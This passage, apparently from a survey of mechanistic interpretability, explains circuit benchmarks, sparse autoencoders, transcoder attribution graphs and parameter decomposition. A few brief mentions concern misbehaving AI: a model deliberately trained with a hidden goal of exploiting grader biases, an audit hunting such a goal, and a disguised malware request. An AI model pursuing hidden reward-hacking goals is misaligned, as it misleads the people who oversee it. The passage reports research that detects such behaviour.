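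*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports a milder interpretation. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from models copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits differed in structure, but each also worked on the other kinds of token. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. When several edges do the same job, a search keeps only some of them, and small differences in the data can change which ones. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests did detect that difference.

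Even interchangeable circuits can make a dangerous behaviour harder to disable, because switching off one circuit may leave another that still produces the behaviour.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues seemed to have confirmed where GPT-2 XL stores facts when they rewrote weights at the location they had identified and the model gave a new answer. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, pointed out that a successful edit at one location does not show that the location is necessary or the best choice. They compared edits across layers and found that patching results gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit. Researchers could change a fact by editing layers where patching had not located it.

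The patching results may still be right despite this finding, because an edit can override a fact on its way to the output, wherever the model normally retrieves it. But the finding removed a popular way to validate such results, and it weakened the hope that engineers could learn where to repair a behaviour by locating it.

### Circuit benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gave the field a common test with hidden questions. It scores circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and measures how far their faithfulness lies from 1 on average, so 0 is best. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods:

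| Task | Model | Random ranking | Best earlier method | Best new entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Multiple choice about colours | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Easy school science | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Multiple choice about colours | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Harder school science | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | No entry |

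Methods have almost no room left to improve on small models by this measure. The gains came from averaging several methods and dropping edges whose effect changed sign between samples. Results for the largest model were weaker, and most teams did not submit any for its harder tasks. Chen and colleagues also object to the design, because rewarding small circuits assumes that a search should converge on one essential core.

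The models studied were still fairly small in 2026. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which examines how consistent circuits are from one input to the next, uses models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The choice of tasks may limit this research more than model size does. Each benchmark task has a short, known answer and a matching prompt that changes that answer. A model's belief that it is being tested doesn't correspond to a single output word, and it is hard to write two prompts that differ only in whether they produce that belief.

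## Sparse dictionaries of features

A circuit of attention heads and MLP layers doesn't show what those components represent, and individual neurons are often polysemantic. From 2023, many researchers tried to solve both problems by studying learned directions instead of neurons, with each direction meant to represent one feature. They based this on the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

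### Two features in one number

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is 0 with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

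In the smallest version there are two features, and h is a single number. The network can store the first feature and ignore the second, or it can store both by computing h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h then stands for the first feature and a negative h for the second:

| Features x | h | Recovered x′ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 and 0.6 | 0 |
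| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.72 |

Sharing causes no error unless both features are active at once and partly cancel, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and suppose both features matter equally. The average error from sharing is p²/3, because errors occur only when both features are active. The average error from ignoring the second feature is p/3 − p²/4, even if the network always outputs that feature's average value.

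| Chance that a feature is active | Error when sharing | Error when ignoring one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 10% | 0.003 | 0.031 |

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. It works only because ReLU removes negative values. Without ReLU, an active first feature would give the second a negative output, and Elhage and colleagues show that storing extra features would then never help.

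How a network with two neurons stores five features of unequal importance depends on how sparse the features are. When all features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon, so each had two fifths of a dimension. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with activation 1 also adds about 0.31 to each neighbour's reading. The network learns a negative bias b to cut off these small false readings. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model to distinguish partial superposition, where some features are missing, from full superposition, where all are represented.

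Larger networks have much more room for features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But the toy model's data were sparse by design, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far the results extend to real networks. If superposition does explain polysemantic neurons, there is a known way to undo it, because mathematicians can often recover a long list of numbers from a short one when most entries in the long list are zero.

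### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts this recovery. It takes the activations a of one layer, turns them into a much longer list f that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds the activations from that list. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the standard equations:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|f_j|

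Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, the direction for one supposed feature, and f contains the features' activations. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes large activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training needs no labels. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the result as a set of linear probes whose labels are not yet known.

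Suppose a layer has two neurons that each carry two unrelated meanings, and the dictionary has a separate entry for each of the four meanings: French text at (1, 0), computer code at (−1, 0), legal language at (0, 1) and sarcasm at (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four directions, and the constants b_enc and b_dec are 0. For the activations a = (2, −1), the encoder computes 2, −2, −1 and 1, and ReLU leaves f = (2, 0, 0, 1). The decoder then adds 2 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0, −1), which gives back (2, −1).

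This perfect reconstruction doesn't have the lowest loss. With λ = 0.4, its loss is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Lowering both activations by 0.2 adds a squared error of 0.08 but cuts the penalty to 1.04, for a total of 1.12. The autoencoder therefore learns to produce activations that are systematically too small, which is called shrinkage. Two variants from 2024 avoid it. TopK keeps only the k largest activations and needs no penalty. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and penalises the number of active entries, whatever their size.

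### From the visual cortex to GPT-4

Interpretability researchers took the idea of sparse dictionaries from neuroscience, where it was developed in the 1990s. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that cells in the visual cortex behave as if they represent images by activating a few elements out of many. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as superposition under another name. Machine learning researchers were using sparse autoencoders by about 2011. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and colleagues helped bring the method into interpretability by learning a dictionary for a transformer's activations and reading the texts that most activated each entry.

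In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. When Heap and colleagues repeated the test, the autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly if the dictionary was large enough and the sparsity penalty's weight, λ, was neither too small nor too large.

Two groups applied the method to language models in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied small open models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. In a blind comparison, one of the Anthropic researchers rated the dictionary entries far more interpretable than the neurons. Anthropic and OpenAI then scaled the method up within eight months:

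| Model | Dictionary entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer (2023) | 4,096 | Reconstructions keep 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction |
| One-layer transformer (2023) | 131,072 | Reconstructions keep 94.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (May 2024) | 1, 4 and 34 million | Fewer than 300 active per token on average, at least 65% of the variance explained |
| GPT-4 (June 2024) | 16 million | With reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicts text like a model trained with about 10% of its compute |

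The method's most famous example is the Claude dictionary's entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, which was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. When the researchers set the entry to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. They also found entries for deception, flattery and dangerous content. Many safety researchers had hoped to find high-level concepts like these, but an entry that is active on texts about lying may not be active when the model itself lies.

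### What the dictionaries miss and distort

The GPT-4 figure in the table expresses reconstruction error as lost training compute. The last few percent of a language model's performance take most of the compute, so even a percentage such as 94.5% can correspond to a large loss. When GPT-4 used the reconstructions, it performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

The dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the dictionary of 34 million features. About 65% of the entries in that dictionary were never active.

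Besides adding new concepts, a larger dictionary often divides a smaller one's concepts into several entries, which is known as feature splitting. In the one-layer transformer, a small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one of which responded mainly to the digits. There may be no dictionary size at which each entry matches one of the network's own features.

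Feature absorption is harder to notice. David Chanin and colleagues found in 2024 that an entry for words starting with "s" was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own entry. The loss function encourages this. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and both have activation 1. Two separate entries incur a penalty of 2λ. A single entry along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a "short" entry that also encodes the first letter, which leaves the general entry inactive on that word. Similarly, an entry that seems to track deception could miss a common kind of deception that has its own entry.

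Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived both splitting and absorption from the training objective. For example, an optimal dictionary never contains an entry that is active only when another specific entry is. Separate entries for "short" and "starts with s" would break this rule. Splitting and absorption may therefore provide little information about the network under study. Dorrell also found that real dictionaries satisfy such rules on their training data, but break them increasingly as the test data become less similar to it.

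Which features a dictionary contains also depends partly on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, changing only the random starting weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 entries, only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. Each dictionary can still be useful, but this result makes it hard to regard any one of them as the list of the model's concepts.

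### Comparisons with simpler methods

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with, so in 2025 several groups asked whether dictionaries help with practical tasks.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained probes on either a model's raw activations or up to 128 dictionary entries, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured whether having dictionary probes among the options improved results on new data. They chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding dictionary probes also didn't help when there was little training data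 or the classes were very unequal in size. When the training data had wrong labels or the type of text changed, plain logistic regression did better than the dictionary probes.

A dictionary entry for "living room" identified sentences containing that phrase with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the entry responded to the English words rather than the idea.

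Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for dictionary probes on one dataset, using each entry's highest activation across the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the share of tasks on which dictionary probes beat the other probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the other probes still used only the last token. When they could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

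Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which used new ways of disguising harmful requests and of making harmless ones look harmful. They expected a probe restricted to a few dictionary entries to ignore misleading details and so generalise better. But an ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, and the dictionary probes did worse. Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half the gap.

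Part of the problem was that the dictionary's reconstructions lost information. A linear probe trained on them scored less than 0.001 lower on the training data but 0.048 lower on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the dictionary had failed to learn the concept or whether "harmful intent" is not one of the model's basic concepts. The result contributed to Google DeepMind's decision to put less effort into dictionaries.

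Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering together in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models, using labels that a language model had written for dictionary entries. A language model generated example texts for each concept. A judge model scored the steered output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. They combined the three scores so that a low one sharply reduced the total.

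| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Dictionary entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The dictionary scored low on detection largely because its entries were poorly labelled. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the entry, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss abstract ideas. The test was also easy, since counting words did almost as well as the best methods. Using labelled examples did not improve steering, where the dictionary did far worse than a simple instruction. The dictionary still steered better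 than the linear probe, so a method that detects a concept accurately doesn't necessarily steer well.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in 2026 with better labels. They compared dictionary entries with the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. An entry active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" received that label. On several of the sites, steering with the newly labelled entries worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, but less well than instructing the model. They kept at most the 50 best matches per site, so their result shows that good entries exist, while AxBench measured more typical ones.

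None of this work showed that newer autoencoders were closing the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* points out that the newer designs had improved reconstruction, which may not be a good guide to usefulness.

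### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues applied the random-network control that had exposed problems with saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 entries in each dictionary, a language model wrote a description of the entry, then used it to judge which passages activated the entry.

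In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave a trained network random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to near chance. An untrained network can score well because text is already sparse, in that any one word is absent from most sentences. Suppose activations have the form a = Dz, where z lists the strength of each feature and is mostly zeros, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying the activations by random weights W gives (WD)z, which contains the same features along new directions.

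Still, dictionary entries for later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while entries for random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. The usual scores did not reflect this difference, although it is the one that matters most to anyone looking for high-level concepts. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that dictionaries learn nothing from training. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap between trained and random weights in the one-layer transformer, and other researchers found one in models trained on chess.

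In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) randomised part of the dictionary instead of the network, fixing either the directions of its entries or their patterns of activity at random values and training the rest. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The near-perfect recovery in the earlier toy experiments evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of artificial data.

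### Looking for unknown concepts

Defenders of dictionaries argue that most of these comparisons test the wrong ability, because a probe can only find a concept that someone has already thought of. Wu and colleagues also distinguish finding known concepts from discovering new ones, and Smith and colleagues still consider dictionaries useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

Sparse dictionaries have exposed flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the dictionary entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They corrected this and similar flaws before training any of the final probes. The dictionary therefore also helped the linear probe that outperformed it. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that was active on ungrammatical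 sentences, including many that a standard dataset labels as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of a sample of the dataset's labels as wrong.

But simpler methods could often make the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled sentences. They could also find misleading cues, like the question marks, by running an ordinary probe on millions of tokens of general text and reading what activated it most. In an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, investigators used a dictionary to look for a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model, but searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative.

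These competing methods needed labelled data or access to the training data. An investigator who has neither, and doesn't know what to look for, has fewer alternatives to a dictionary. Success is also hardest to measure in this case, because nobody knows how many important concepts the dictionary missed.

### Checking a feature before relying on it

Much of the 2026 work on dictionaries examines when an entry can be trusted. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) feeds the reconstructed activations into the rest of the model to check whether the model's predictions are preserved. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that dictionaries contain polysemantic and redundant entries that the usual measures don't detect.

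Researchers often choose dictionary entries because they are active when a behaviour occurs, then switch them off or amplify them to change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that an entry's activity during a behaviour does not, in general, determine even whether the intervention will strengthen or weaken that behaviour. Ordinary prompts move the activations in only some directions, so two models can agree on all of those prompts but respond differently when an intervention pushes the activations in other directions.

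In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the dictionary entry ranked first by activity hardly changed this, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but across four pairs of models and dictionaries, predictions based on activity got the direction of the effect right in only 17 to 35% of removals. This is probably in part because the probe read only the last token and so predicted no effect for entries active elsewhere.

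The gradient of the output with respect to the activations predicted the direction correctly in 91 to 97% of cases. This check takes little compute, only one backward pass per prompt, but like a circuit search, it requires an output to measure, such as the probability of "Turkish".

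## Breaking down computations instead of activations

A sparse dictionary lists the features present at one point in a model. If features for Dallas, Texas and Austin are all active while a model answers a question, the list doesn't show whether "Texas" led to "Austin" or the model went straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares features to the cells of an organism, which can be identified without knowing how they interact.

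Researchers can't read the interactions between features directly from the weights, because an MLP layer sits between one dictionary and the next. A feature affects later features through thousands of neurons, and it may push a neuron over its threshold only when a second feature is also active, so no fixed number describes its influence.

### Imitating a layer

A transcoder has almost the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Its features read from the residual stream and write back to it, bypassing the layer's original neurons.

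Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the feature activations, and ŷ^ℓ approximates the MLP output y^ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and y^ℓ, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features.

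Crosscoders, introduced in 2024, use one shared list of features to describe the activations of several layers or of two models. Blackwell, in *Understanding Circuits in Large Language Models*, recommends them for tracking which features emerge during fine-tuning. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder because it still rewrites activations as a sum of learned features.

Swapping every MLP layer for its imitation gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. The replacement model built with it had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

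That is too inaccurate for studying a single prompt, so they made two adjustments. They added back the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation, as an "error node", and they froze the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at the values the original model had produced. The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the influence of feature s on a later feature t becomes a simple product:

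A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) adds up the weights along all the direct paths between them. Suppose a "Dallas" feature with activation 4 has a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, a "state" feature contributes 1, and an error node contributes 0.5. The "Texas" feature then receives 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 before its threshold applies. The attribution graph is the full set of these numbers. It can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

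### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, with a transcoder of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The analysis had four steps:

1. **Label.** They read the texts that activate each feature in the pruned graph, and grouped features with similar roles by hand, for example under "Texas" or "say a capital".
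2. **Trace.** One path ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". There was also a shortcut from "Dallas" to the answer.
3. **Suppress.** In the original model, they pushed the "Dallas" features below zero. The "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.
4. **Swap.** They suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" features that they had found with "Oakland" in the prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".

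The swap is the best evidence here because the graph predicted a specific new answer and the original model gave it. If the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, we would not expect the swap to make it name the capital of California.

Lindsey and colleagues also used the method to find something closer to a high-level concept. They studied a model that researchers had trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the systems that grade its answers. Features for those biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when the biases were irrelevant. The researchers knew about the goal beforehand, which made it easier to find than an unknown goal would be.

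### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Part of the problem is the error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% when each layer had a separate transcoder.

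Errors can also concentrate where an investigator most needs an answer. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

Freezing attention has a drawback too. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Circuit researchers had already explained cases like this with induction heads, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backwards in such cases.

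The imitation may also reach the right output by a different route. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is shorter but hides how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other along the chain. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the adjusted replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later (0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but became less similar in later layers.

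Feature splitting also persisted. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even narrower features, so people had to group the features by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if this method reveals no problem in a model, that is only very modest evidence that the model is safe. They call the method a "stepping stone" and expect to replace it. Other groups nevertheless adopted it quickly. Anthropic released free software for it in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

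Transcoders are a borderline case when counting interpretability methods. Researchers use them to break down a layer's computation instead of its activations, and judge them by whether the model's output and its response to interventions stay the same. These two differences put transcoders outside the dictionary family, but only barely, because they share its equations and many of its faults.

### Splitting the weights

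Parameter decomposition dispenses with the imitation and works on the model's own weights. It writes them as a sum of components, chosen to meet three demands that *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* sets out:

- **Faithful:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimal:** any one input needs as few components as possible.
- **Simple:** each component involves as little machinery as possible. Otherwise the whole model could count as a single component.

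A small table of weights shows the idea. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where

W = [0.6, 0.8; 0.8, −0.6]

W is the sum of two components, one for each row. The first reads the direction (0.6, 0.8) and writes to the first output, and the second reads (0.8, −0.6) and writes to the second output. For the input (0.6, 0.8), the output is (1, 0). The second component reads 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so removing it changes nothing. Removing a single weight from the second row does change the output, because the other weight's contribution is no longer cancelled. On this input, the model uses all four weights but only one of the two components.

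Researchers have published three main versions of parameter decomposition. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the second version to Jenga, in which players try to remove blocks without toppling the tower.

| Version | How it works | Where researchers applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based (2025) | Each component is as large as the whole model, which takes a great deal of memory | Toy models with known mechanisms |
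| Stochastic (2025) | Components are small parts of one weight table; random partial removals test which ones an input needs | Toy models, and one layer of GPT-2 small |
| Adversarial (2026) | As above, but a search also looks for the most damaging removals | A complete language model with 67 million parameters |

The 2026 version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, most of whom work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, or on the research programme MATS. They write each weight table as a sum of components u_c v_cᵀ, where v_c is the direction a component reads and u_c the direction it writes to. A second network estimates the importance g_c of each component at each token, from 0 to 1. The altered weights are

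W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A component with importance 1 must be kept, while one with importance 0 can be kept, removed, or partly removed. Training adjusts the components and the importance estimates so that few components matter at each token and the output hardly changes, whichever allowed values m_c takes.

Without the last condition, the method could create a separate component for each training text, mark all the others as unimportant and reproduce every output perfectly, while revealing nothing about how the model works. Requiring that unimportant components can also stay on, in any combination, prevents this because thousands of invented components would then disturb the output.

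The decomposition used about 10,000 components for the whole model, and an average of 205 at each token. Making more components available didn't cause them to split. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the 10,000 above), while transcoders used nearly every extra feature.

The method also handles attention layers, which transcoders leave out. One pair of components directed attention to the most recent tokens in several heads at once, and deleting the pair's contribution removed that attention in all of those heads. Studying one head at a time would have treated this single behaviour as several separate ones.

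The accuracy results are more ordinary. With only the important components switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the full model had after 12% of its training. The decomposition predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders for the same goal as the decomposition.

### Six components or 150

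After "The princess lost", the 67-million-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components behind this prediction in two ways. First they searched for the smallest set that predicts "her" when all other components are off. They found six components, which form two paths. One carries the information that the princess is female to the next position, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

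They then searched for the most damaging way to switch the discarded components partly back on, and the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Random combinations had left it at 0.969, so a random check would have missed the problem. A second set, built to withstand such a search, had 150 components and kept the probability at 0.443. The six components are enough to produce "her", but many of the other components suppress other words.

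This result matters for circuit research in general, because many circuits come from the first kind of search. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says in its online summary that the result "casts some doubt" on such findings. A tidy circuit may describe one way to get an answer but omit most of what the model does to get it.

The new decomposition doesn't fully pass its own test either. The KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's (0 means identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

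They also edited the model by changing what one component writes, which made it complete most emoticons as surprised faces. Light retraining on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. Another difficulty came up in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The method separates components by when they are needed, so it has trouble telling circuits apart if the model uses several of them on every token.

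In the announcement that LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) carried in May, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. That is still a prediction, since the largest model they have fully decomposed has less than one-twentieth as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI finished in 2019.

### Shai's objection and Sharkey's reply

Lee Sharkey, who worked on all three versions, wrote *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* partly to present parameter decomposition as a way to overcome the faults of dictionaries. Adam Shai, another researcher, replied that it didn't sound very different from existing work, "just replacing activations with parameters". He illustrated this by rewriting Sharkey's case as an argument for "Activation Decomposition", which is what dictionary researchers already do. Shai also thought that people who call features fundamental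 usually mean representations the model uses, which is why they test them with interventions.

Sharkey answered that the essay hadn't called the method a new paradigm, or even a new "wave" of research. The method is meant to fix the problems with dictionaries, so it keeps most of the ideas behind them. But Sharkey expected it to make terms such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing. The essay defines a feature as any property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, and a mechanism as a component that meets the three demands. Dictionary researchers start from features and have never agreed on what a feature is.

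Sharkey's stronger argument is that components have to add up to weights that already exist, whereas nothing limits how many entries a dictionary has or how narrow they become. Another reader objected that a researcher could still end up with a few components that make sense and one large remainder that doesn't. The 2026 results partly answer this objection. When Bushnaq and colleagues left out the remainder and kept all the components, the model's prediction error rose only from 2.71 to 2.72.

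Shai is right that parameter decomposition and dictionary learning use the same operation, since both learn a large set of parts and use a few at a time. But parameter decomposition breaks down parameters rather than activations, and it has to preserve the output under every combination of removals, which no dictionary has to do. It is therefore more than a variant of dictionary learning. It belongs with transcoders, which also aim to reproduce a computation with few active parts, although it differs more from dictionaries than they do.

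### Training a model to be readable

Researchers can also train a model to be less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Having only a few connections per neuron makes it harder for the model to spread a concept across many places.

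The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well, keeping each part of the model outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

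The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron is active on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Removing the circuits' nodes from the full models severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

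A second circuit led to a successful prediction. The model judges how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens. A longer list should dilute this average and cause errors, and both this model and ordinary models of similar ability did fail on long lists.

These are clear explanations of small behaviours. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day of work on each. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, took a broader sample. They removed one nonzero weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, and checked the rule on new text:

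| Model | Weights with a rule that held up |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| A second sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to explain, but even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule for when they matter. Such a rule also doesn't describe what a weight does.

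At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

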